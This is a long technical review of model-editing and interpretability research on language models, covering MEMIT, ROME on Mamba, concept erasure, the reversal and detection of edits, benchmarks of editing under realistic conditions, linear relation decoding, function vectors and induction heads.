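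In the two-dimensional example with C₀ as the identity, this formula moves the output for (1, 0) only halway, to (0.5, 0.5), whereas ROME moves it all the way to (0, 1). The softer rule may explain why ROME generalised slightly better when inserting only a few facts, though it was somewhat less specific. With thousands of facts, enforcing every one exactly would be far more disruptive.

To spread the change, the team first chose a range of layers where MLP outputs mattered most in causal tracing. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, these were layers 3 to 8. The procedure then runs as follows:

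1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a change to the hidden state after layer 8, at the subject's last token, that makes the model give the new answer.
2. The formula edits layer 3 so that it supplies about one sixth of that change for every fact.
3. The researcher runs the edited model again to see how much of the change is still missing, since an edit to one layer alters the inputs to all later ones.
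4. Layer 4 then supplies a fifth of what is missing, layer 5 a quarter, and so on, until layer 8 supplies all that remains.

The team spread the edit across six layers because smaller changes to the weights tend to do less damage. If each layer made its share of the change exactly, all six would contribute equally. In the team's tests, editing more layers improved all three measures, while editing late MLP layers or attention layers worked considerably worse.

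The main test inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into one copy of the model.

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
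| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |

ROME's three scores near 50% are what choosing between the two answers at random would give, so they don't mean that half the edits worked. After ROME's edits, the model's texts also had almost nothing in common with reference texts about the new answers. Fine-tuning scored fairly well, but the resulting model mostly repeated itself. A measure of variety in its text fell from 622 to 294, compared with 620 for MEMIT. MEND's specificity is so high because it hardly changed the model.

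MEMIT also passed a stricter test with 10,000 true facts from zsRE, which requires the right answer to be the most probable one. Accuracy rose from 26.4% to 96.7% on the original questions and from 25.8% to 89.7% on rewordings, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. In a smaller demonstration, the team taught GPT-J the results of the November 2022 US elections within a week of the vote. In another, they inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and the model's accuracy on them rose from 53% to 86%.

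Some kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, were harder to change cleanly than others. The 10,000 edits were made in a single batch and took 7.4 hours, mostly because the team's code searched for the new hidden states one by one. When MEMIT edits were instead made to GPT-J one after another, catastrophic forgetting began at about 1,400 edits, according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). All these scores show only that the method beat the alternatives of 2022 on models of that time with up to 20 billion parameters.

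### Other knowledge and other architectures

CounterFact covers statements with a single right answer, which the subject largely determines. Common-sense questions can have several right answers, since an apple can be green or red but not transparent. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, a study from outside the lab, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) tested whether MEMIT could correct a model's judgments about statements such as "soil absorbs oil". GPT-2 did poorly on this task at first, and causal tracing found no pattern in it. After the team trained it to judge such statements, causal tracing found clear sites at the subject, verb and object.

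MEMIT's editing formula carried over to common sense, but researchers had to change where they applied it. Editing only at the subject, as with facts, gave mediocre results. When they let the position vary and chose the layers more carefully, MEMIT beat further fine-tuning by about 11 points on two test sets, measured by F1, a standard accuracy score.

The lab tried ROME on a less similar architecture in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024). Mamba is a language model with neither attention heads nor MLP layers. Each of its layers is a single block with two paths. One path carries information forward from earlier tokens, and the other, called a gate, controls how much of it gets through. The block multiplies the outputs of the two paths, and a final matrix converts the product into the block's output. Any of the block's matrices could in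 principle serve as ROME's memory, so the team had to find out which ones work.

They began with causal tracing, replacing the subject instead of adding noise to it. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba, hidden states again had strong effects in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. But the roles of the components were less distinct than in a transformer, where MLP outputs have a strong effect at the subject and little effect at the end. None of the values inside a Mamba block showed this pattern.

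The team then ran ROME on three matrices in every layer, with 2,000 CounterFact records. Editing any of the three worked well over a range of early to middle layers. The final output matrix gave the best results, with good generalisation and competitive specificity. The gate's matrix was less dependable, with sudden drops at some middle layers. For both matrices, generalisation declined after about layer 43, close to where tracing had found that hidden states at the subject stop mattering.

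Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from the task rather than the architecture, since any model that processes text from left to right can't identify a name until it reaches the last token. Testing one model of each kind provides only weak evidence for this, but the result shows that ROME needs only a suitable matrix, which doesn't have to be in a transformer's MLP layer.

The lab has also edited image generators. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits a written prompt. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), the lab and its collaborators used an exact formula to change such a model's attention weights, as MEMIT does for MLP weights. In a single model, they removed the styles of 100 artists, made the pictures for 35 professions more balanced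 in gender and race, and made inappropriate images less likely, while trying to preserve all other concepts. They removed the artists' styles to make the model unable to produce them, rather than to replace one answer with another as in a factual edit.

### Erasing knowledge

The lab pursued that aim in language models in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024; presented at NeurIPS in 2025), by Gandikota, Sheridan Feucht, Samuel Marks and Bau. Their method, ELM, trains a model to lose a whole field of knowledge instead of a single fact. One part of the training objective erases the concept and another keeps the model's writing fluent when the subject comes up, although in larger models the first part alone did both.

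The test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks. After erasure, the models scored close to 25%, the level of random guessing, but kept high scores on tests of general knowledge and language. They also wrote more fluently about the erased topics than models treated with two rival methods, RMU and RepNoise.

A model that scores at chance no longer picks the right answer to those questions, but the information may still be in the weights, and another prompt might bring it out. The same caution applies to single facts, and for ROME there is direct evidence. The formula adds a term to W, so anyone who has kept the original matrix can undo the edit by subtraction. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo edits without the original matrix and without knowing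 which fact had changed.

Their method breaks the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices and discards the largest few. In GPT-2 XL, the largest one pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update. Discarding it alone restored the model's original answer in 87% of 310 cases, and discarding the eleven largest restored it in 94.5%. The best results were about 80% for GPT-J and Llama-3 8B, but only 63% for Qwen-2.5 7B, where the update stood out less from the rest of the matrix. So the old fact was often still recoverable after a ROME edit. The team didn't test erasure methods such as ELM, which may leave less of the old fact behind.

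They also showed that a model trained on 600 edited matrices could identify the inserted answer from the weights alone in 99% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen. This could help expose misinformation planted in a model, a misuse the lab had warned of in the ROME and MEMIT papers.

A change in a model's answers can't give the guarantee that people may need when they want the model to forget private data or dangerous knowledge. Bau is a co-author of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which challenges common expectations of unlearning methods and draws lessons for policy and research. NeurIPS accepted it as a position paper in 2025, according to Bau's *Publications* page, the same year as the lab's own paper on erasure.

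## Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

The 2022 paper claims that restoring hidden states in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL brings back the right answer, that editing an MLP layer there changes the answer, and that the middle MLP layers therefore store the fact. Causal tracing supports the first claim, despite the doubts about noise, and ROME's scores support the second. The conclusion about storage also requires that an edit works because it changes the place where the model stores the fact.

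Meng and colleagues tried to support this premise by running ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalised best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. At earlier or later tokens, the edits generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both. The team concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

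But this test compares two averages. If edits work because they change the layer where a fact is stored, the match should also hold for individual facts. If tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better on the first.

### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly. They restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token as that layer's tracing effect. A value of 1 meant that the restoration brought back the full original probability. They then ran ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and scored each edit as follows:

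rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, it was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. Many facts had their largest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet the edits worked on them too. The team also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each variable could predict.

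| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with scores for rewordings and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second set of facts. They also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Across all these methods and several editing goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to predict, but tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points.

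The team varied the editing goal to try to make editing more like tracing. GPT-J correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain, and a standard edit would insert a false answer such as Sweden. The team also tried making "Spain" less probable, making it more probable, and inserting whatever answer the model gave when they added noise to the subject. In the version closest to causal tracing, they added noise to the university's name and edited the model to answer "Spain" anyway. This gave the clearest positive relationship between tracing effects and editing success, but tracing effects explained only about 3% more of the variation. Tracing didn't help choose which layer to edit even when the goal was to erase a fact, where knowing its location would seem most useful.

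### How an edit can override other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at other layers. This is plausible because a vector added to the hidden state at layer 6 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. ROME also takes the other layers' contributions into account when it searches for the new value. A successful edit shows that a vector at the edited layer can control the answer, but the old answer might have come from somewhere else.

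The team sums up its hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the original conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 18 can't show that the fact was stored there before the edit. The two papers cite conflicting evidence on whether layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues relied on a finding that changing the order of layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues point to evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, and they leave the conflict to future work.

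These results don't refute causal tracing. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact while the model processes a sentence, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. They credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token. ROME does work better there on average, but they add that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence for this too. Their experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

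The severing experiment, in which the team froze the MLP outputs, is therefore the better evidence that middle MLP layers supply facts, and ROME's success adds little to it.

### Reading a fact out of the subject's vector

Storage is also only part of recall. The vector at the end of "Miles Davis" is used to answer questions about both his instrument and his birthplace, so something must select the right attribute. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that specific attention heads do this, each specialising in particular relations. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, including Bau and Arnab Sen Sharma from his lab, examined what calculation the model performs. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024.

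Their hypothesis was that for a given relation, such as "plays the instrument", the whole path from the subject's vector to the answer is nearly linear. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. Then

o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how each number in o responds to a small change in each number in s. The team calculated these derivatives from the model for eight examples of the relation and averaged them. The vector b is the average of what remains after subtracting Ws from o. The constant β, which they set once for each model, corrects for W's tendency to underestimate how much o changes. This procedure doesn't train a probe, so it avoids the risk that a probe learns the task itself.

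The researchers collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts and tested GPT-J on the facts it could complete correctly. A map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it predicts the same first token as the full model. For almost half the relations, the map's faithfulness was over 60%. The maps worked much worse when applied to the subject's initial vectors, before the model's layers added anything. This fits the account that early and middle layers add facts to the subject's representation.

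Other relations had no such map. No linear method the team tried exceeded 6% for company chief executives, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. The least linear relations tended to have people or companies as answers. The team suggests there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

A map that predicts the answer might still not reflect how the model gets it, so Hernandez and colleagues ran an intervention. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis instead of "trumpet", they took the final hidden state o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and worked backwards to the change needed in Davis's vector. With β set to 1, it is

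Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, the team used a low-rank approximation of the inverse, because small errors can make the exact inverse unreliable. The intervention mostly worked for the same relations that had faithful maps, with a correlation of 0.84 when the team chose the settings that gave the strongest causal effects. For almost every relation, the intervention succeeded more often than the map predicted the answer.

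This suggests how ROME could work even if the layer it edits is not the only place the fact is stored. The value it inserts only has to change the subject's vector so that the later calculation gives the new answer. For relations with a linear map, recall depends both on the weights that build the vector and on those that extract the attribute from it, so the fact may not be stored in any single layer.

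The maps can also recover facts that the model doesn't output. The team gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for a completion. The right answer was the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. When the team applied the relation's map to the hidden states at the last mention of the subject, the right answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The model can retain information that contradicts its answer, so a new answer after an edit is weak evidence that the old fact has gone.

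### Scores under realistic conditions

CounterFact's main scores are lenient, and later studies often used similarly easy tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead tested edits meant to correct models' wrong answers. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing datasets. They let the edited model write until it stopped on its own, then had another language model judge the whole answer.

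Six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions in Llama-2 7B, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. Two methods that add new components to the model lowered the average, with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The team used a corrected version of ROME because the original code computed keys inconsistently.

To find out which testing choices inflated the scores, they changed one at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3 8B.

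| Test, with each row adding one change | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own output | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

In the usual test, researchers give the model the correct preceding words as it predicts each word of an answer, so one mistake can't lead to others. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Removing the cut-off caused the largest drop in measured success, because edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, such as that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Part of the gap therefore reflects whether the model can finish an answer properly, which matters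 to users but is separate from whether the edit inserted the fact.

Other researchers have begun to adopt these conditions. *EtCon* (2025), which proposes a new editing method, also uses a model to judge complete answers, and it has the edited model reason step by step before answering.

### What happens after many edits

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, much as corrections would arrive in use. ROME's success rate under realistic conditions fell to 0.1% on all three models they tested, and MEMIT's fell to 0.2% or less. The models also lost nearly all their correct answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning kept between 23% and 53% of its edits, outperforming both methods, which reversed the 2022 results, but it also badly damaged unrelated answers.

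MEMIT's earlier success with 10,000 facts came from inserting them all in one batch. In the new study, it again did best with a single batch, but it scored below 30% on 1,000 facts in Llama-3 8B. When the team split 100 edits into five batches in a smaller test, each new batch damaged the earlier edits, and MEMIT became less effective at inserting new facts.

ROME's formula is designed to keep the average disturbance to ordinary keys small. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, adds a stricter safeguard called a null-space constraint. It allows only a change Δ that gives zero when multiplied by any protected key, so the layer's outputs for those keys stay exactly the same.

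In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit had to map (1, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose it must also preserve the output for the common key (0.6, 0.8). The only matrix that does both has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It maps the unprotected key (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), which is further from the original output than the (0.64, 0.36) that ROME's formula gave. Also protecting (0, 1) would make the edit impossible. The constraint therefore works only if the protected keys leave some directions free, and it doesn't protect other keys.

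Adding earlier edits to the protected set also helps. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took this idea from the AlphaEdit paper and applied it to nine methods, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. With this change, MEMIT inserted 98.2% of new answers from a large CounterFact set into Llama-3 8B, compared with 95.6% for AlphaEdit. So the collapse seems preventable without a null-space constraint, at least with batches of this size and prompts that match the edits.

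General abilities can survive an edit too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a variant of MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in hidden tokens instead of going from left to right. After editing, LLaDA's average score on six standard tests stayed within 0.5 points of the unedited model's score, and Dream's stayed within 1.8. But all six tests have single-token answers, so they would miss the problems with longer answers that Yang and colleagues found.

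### Does the model treat the new statement as true?

A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also place it in Italy. Benchmarks such as RippleEdits and MQuAKE test implied facts like this, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which edited models often failed questions that combine several facts. A model might fail these because it can't combine facts well, so the team chose simpler tests. They changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also made an edit with "is not English" and tested it with "is". In both cases, a model that had learned the statement should avoid answering "English".

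The figures below show how often Llama-3 8B gave the inserted answer. Only the first column should be high.

| Facts and method | Edit with "is", test with "is" | Edit with "is", test with "is not" | Edit with "is not", test with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| zsRE, MEMIT | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
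| MQuAKE, MEMIT | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| MQuAKE, AlphaEdit | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| Wiki-Counterfact, AlphaEdit | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that every method collapses on all four sets is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact, where the edited model rarely gave the inserted answer after "is not". A model that handled negation badly before editing would also score poorly in the middle column, so those scores need to be compared with the unedited model's. That explanation fits the last column less well, because nothing would lead an unedited model to favour "English" after "is".

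These methods compute the key before the model reaches "is" or "is not", which helps explain the result. The edit can link "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words between them.

In another test, the team asked edited models whether the inserted statement was true or false. With MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 7B gave the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact edits but labeled only 37.3% of the new statements true. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Random guessing would label about 50% true. The edited models often completed a sentence with the new fact but did not label it true when asked.

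An edit can also make the new answer too prominent. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that after ROME edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model brings up Rome when the tower is mentioned more than it brought up Paris before the edit. This behavior looks more like a strong association between two names than a corrected belief about a building.

### Detecting edits, and what editing is for

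The same excess makes edits easier to detect. Youssef and colleagues identified inserted answers from the weights alone, and they mainly credit the excess for their success. They gave the model five meaningless placeholder tokens, inserted an edited matrix, and trained other weights to output the inserted answer. On kinds of fact absent from the training examples, accuracy was still 99.7% for GPT-2 XL, 91% for Llama-3 8B and 87% for Qwen-2.5 7B.

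Their method for reversing edits can also help distinguish edited weights from unedited ones. It removes inserted answers more reliably than it restores original ones. In Qwen, it removed about 74% of the inserted answers and restored at most 63% of the original ones. The return of original answers fits the idea that an edit overrides a fact, but it doesn't show which layer supplied the fact.

The most obvious application is still keeping models up to date, and Youssef and colleagues give the example of changing the name a model gives for Germany's chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. The evidence for doing this routinely is poor, given the results after successive edits. Liu and colleagues describe a system that instead retrieves current facts from an external store, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that putting new information in the prompt may work better for answering questions.

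The case for editing is stronger in research, where it can test whether a proposed mechanism controls a model's output. Hase and colleagues point out that many researchers edit only the component they have identified and treat success as confirmation. To support a claim about location, they would also need to show that edits elsewhere work less well, and that the size of a component's measured effect predicts how well editing it works.

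## What is a function vector, and what does it show about learning from examples?

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a capable language model will usually answer "slow". This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the pairs and make the result available at the final token, where it predicts the answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the internal value that represents the task, using the same kind of mediation analysis that the lab had used for facts. Eric Todd, the first author, was Bau's student, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2024.

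They first ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts and averaged the hidden states at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average to the hidden state for a new word in a zero-shot prompt, which contains no examples. GPT-J produced the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The averaged state therefore contained information about the task that the model could use in another prompt, and the team set out to extract it more cleanly.

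### Building the vector

Because only attention moves information between positions, the team tested every head separately. Let a(p) be one head's output at the last token of prompt p. Its average over the set P of prompts for task t is

ā(t) = (1/|P|) Σ a(p)

The set includes only prompts that the model completes correctly. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging should remove most of what is specific to "fast" or "big" and leave what the antonym prompts have in common.

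Next, the team shuffled the answers in the examples to give prompts like "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", which no longer demonstrate a task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured

causal indirect effect = P(answer) with the head's output replaced − P(answer) on the shuffled prompt

The measure is the same as in causal tracing, but the inserted value is an average over many prompts, so it contains little information about the answer to any particular prompt.

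Averaging the effects over all tasks and shuffled prompts gives each head a single score. The team kept the set A of heads with the highest scores and added up their average outputs:

v(t) = Σ ā(t), summed over the heads in A

This sum is the function vector for task t. The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The team used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and roughly proportional numbers for larger models, up to 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the chosen heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and from the last token they attend mainly to the examples' answers, such as "cold" and "small".

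Researchers apply the vector by adding it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 15 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B).

### What the vector does in a new prompt

The team collected more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating from English to French, forming past tenses, and forming plurals. They tested only words the model got right when given ten examples, so a score of 100% would mean the vector recovered all of that ability.

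| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with the vector | No examples | No examples, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot columns show the harder test, because even shuffled examples indicate what kind of word should come next. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Across 20 other prompt formats, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. Accuracy with the vector varied widely between formats.

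The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. The team added it at the last token of the prompt and at each new token, then checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. Across five sentence openings, GPT-J's success rate rose from under 3% to between 46% and 68%. Even after the opening "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model wrote the antonym 52.7% of the time. With the English-French vector, GPT-J continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". Sometimes it also translated the rest of the sentence, although the examples contained only single words.

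Adding the vector in late layers had little effect. Todd and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector triggers later computations that perform the task, rather than performing it itself. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this more directly with three-token patterns such as ABB. A function vector raised zero-shot accuracy to 86%, but accuracy fell to 13% when the researchers disabled the later heads that retrieve the answer. In a blog post, Bau (2023) compared function vectors to function references, which let a program pass a procedure around as data and run it later.

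Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson independently reported a similar finding in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They wrote their examples with arrows, as in "hot → cold", and took the task vector from the hidden state at the last arrow. A task vector is a whole hidden state, while a function vector contains only the contributions of selected heads. When Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, adding a function vector gave a zero-shot accuracy of 57.5%, compared with only 9.5% for an averaged hidden state. These results don't show which of the two published methods is better, because Hendel's team used different models and tasks.

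Neither method shows how the model computes the vector from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Such a vector would summarise the examples but might not encode a general rule.

### More than a list of likely answers

A simpler explanation is that the vector makes a class of words more probable, such as the names of capitals, and the rest of the model picks the one that fits. Todd and colleagues tested this by converting each function vector into word probabilities, as a model does with its last hidden state. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for past tenses gave "received" and "changed". But the antonym vector gave words that suggest reversal, such as "negate", and the English-French vector gave nonsense.

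They then asked whether the word probabilities alone were enough to make a working vector. They used optimisation to build a new vector that matched the probabilities of either the top 100 words or all 50,000 in GPT-J's vocabulary.

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
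| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top words alone are not enough, though they achieve much of the effect for capitals. The last column is harder to interpret. Matching every word worked nearly as well as the original vector for French, but for capitals it did worse than matching only 100 words, and its scores varied a lot between runs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also argues that function vectors work in ways that decoding them into words doesn't reveal.

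Function vectors also differ from arithmetic on word vectors, in which adding a fixed offset turns "France" into "Paris". No fixed offset d can produce antonyms in both directions, because hot + d = cold and cold + d = hot together give 2d = 0, so the offset would change nothing. The antonym vector works because later layers process it together with the word.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

The team next tried to make new tasks by combining vectors. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to give the first item's capital, and a third is to copy the last item. They used the vectors for these tasks to calculate one for giving the last item's capital:

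v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

Suppose each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that determines what to do with it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel out, leaving those for "last" and "capital", and the model should answer "Paris".

The GPT-J results include items the model got wrong even with examples, so the first column shows how well it could do each task with examples.

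| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Vector from examples | Vector from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

The calculated vector did better than ten examples on three tasks, including capitals, where it nearly doubled the accuracy. It almost completely failed on antonyms and French, and on past tenses and plurals it was less than a third as accurate as the examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because models select a word and transform it by separate mechanisms, but that alone doesn't explain why capitals combine so much better than antonyms. The lab has since described attention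 heads that process lists, which it calls filter heads.

### Do induction heads do the same job?

When Todd and colleagues published, the leading account of in-context learning centred on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the rare word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and later reaches "w" again. An earlier head has recorded at each position which token came just before. The induction head uses this record to find the position after the first "w", and raises the probability of the token there, "ax".

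Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads underlie a wide range of in-context learning. Part of their evidence was that induction heads appear suddenly in training, at about the point where models get better at using earlier text. But copying can't produce "slow" from a prompt that contains only "hot", "cold", "big", "small" and "fast". Todd and colleagues call tasks like this abstractive, as opposed to extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt.

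Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They scored every head on both measures and found little overlap between the top sets, with function-vector heads in slightly deeper layers. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. To separate the effects of the two kinds, they disabled the top function-vector heads that were not also among the top 2% of induction heads, and vice versa. They disabled a head by replacing its output with an average, which removes what it contributes to a particular prompt.

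Across twelve models, Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling function-vector heads harmed learning from a few examples more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models. They also found that induction heads strongly affect the older measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. That measure is a poor guide to how well a model performs tasks when given examples. The two accounts conflicted partly because they were based on measurements of different abilities.

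The balance also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Both relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, although function-vector heads remained important in all of them.

Not all the heads that respond to a task help with it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads by how sensitive they were to the labels in the examples, and found some that make the correct answer less likely in three Pythia models. Todd and colleagues chose the heads that most increased the probability of the right answer, so their method would have left these out, and a function vector captures only the helpful part of the model's response to the examples.

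### Copying words and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), the lab showed that four language models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, copy text in two ways. These resemble the two routes that psychologists describe in reading, one that converts letters to sounds and one that goes straight to a word's meaning. Some patients who have lost the first route read "canary" as "parrot".

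To find heads that copy whole words, the team repeated a sequence of random tokens that ended in a name of several tokens, then made a damaged version in which other tokens replaced the first occurrence. They moved one head's output from the intact prompt to the damaged one, at the token just before the name's second occurrence, and measured the change in the probability of the name's *second* token. With "waxwing", for example, they checked whether a head promotes "ax" before the model has reached "w". If it does, it probably carries information about the whole word. The team called these heads concept induction heads, and used a similar test with random tokens to find ordinary, token-level induction heads.

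The two sets hardly overlapped. Token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to the last token of the next word, much as causal tracing had found information about a subject at the end of its name. To see what each set does, the team gave the models lists of ten words followed by the beginning of a matching list, and disabled one set at a time. In Llama-2 7B:

- Without concept heads, translation, synonyms and antonyms suffered, but exact copying didn't.
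- Without token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate.
- English words could be copied without either set, since the other was enough.

The results were similar in the Llama-3 and OLMo-2 models but less clear in Pythia. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

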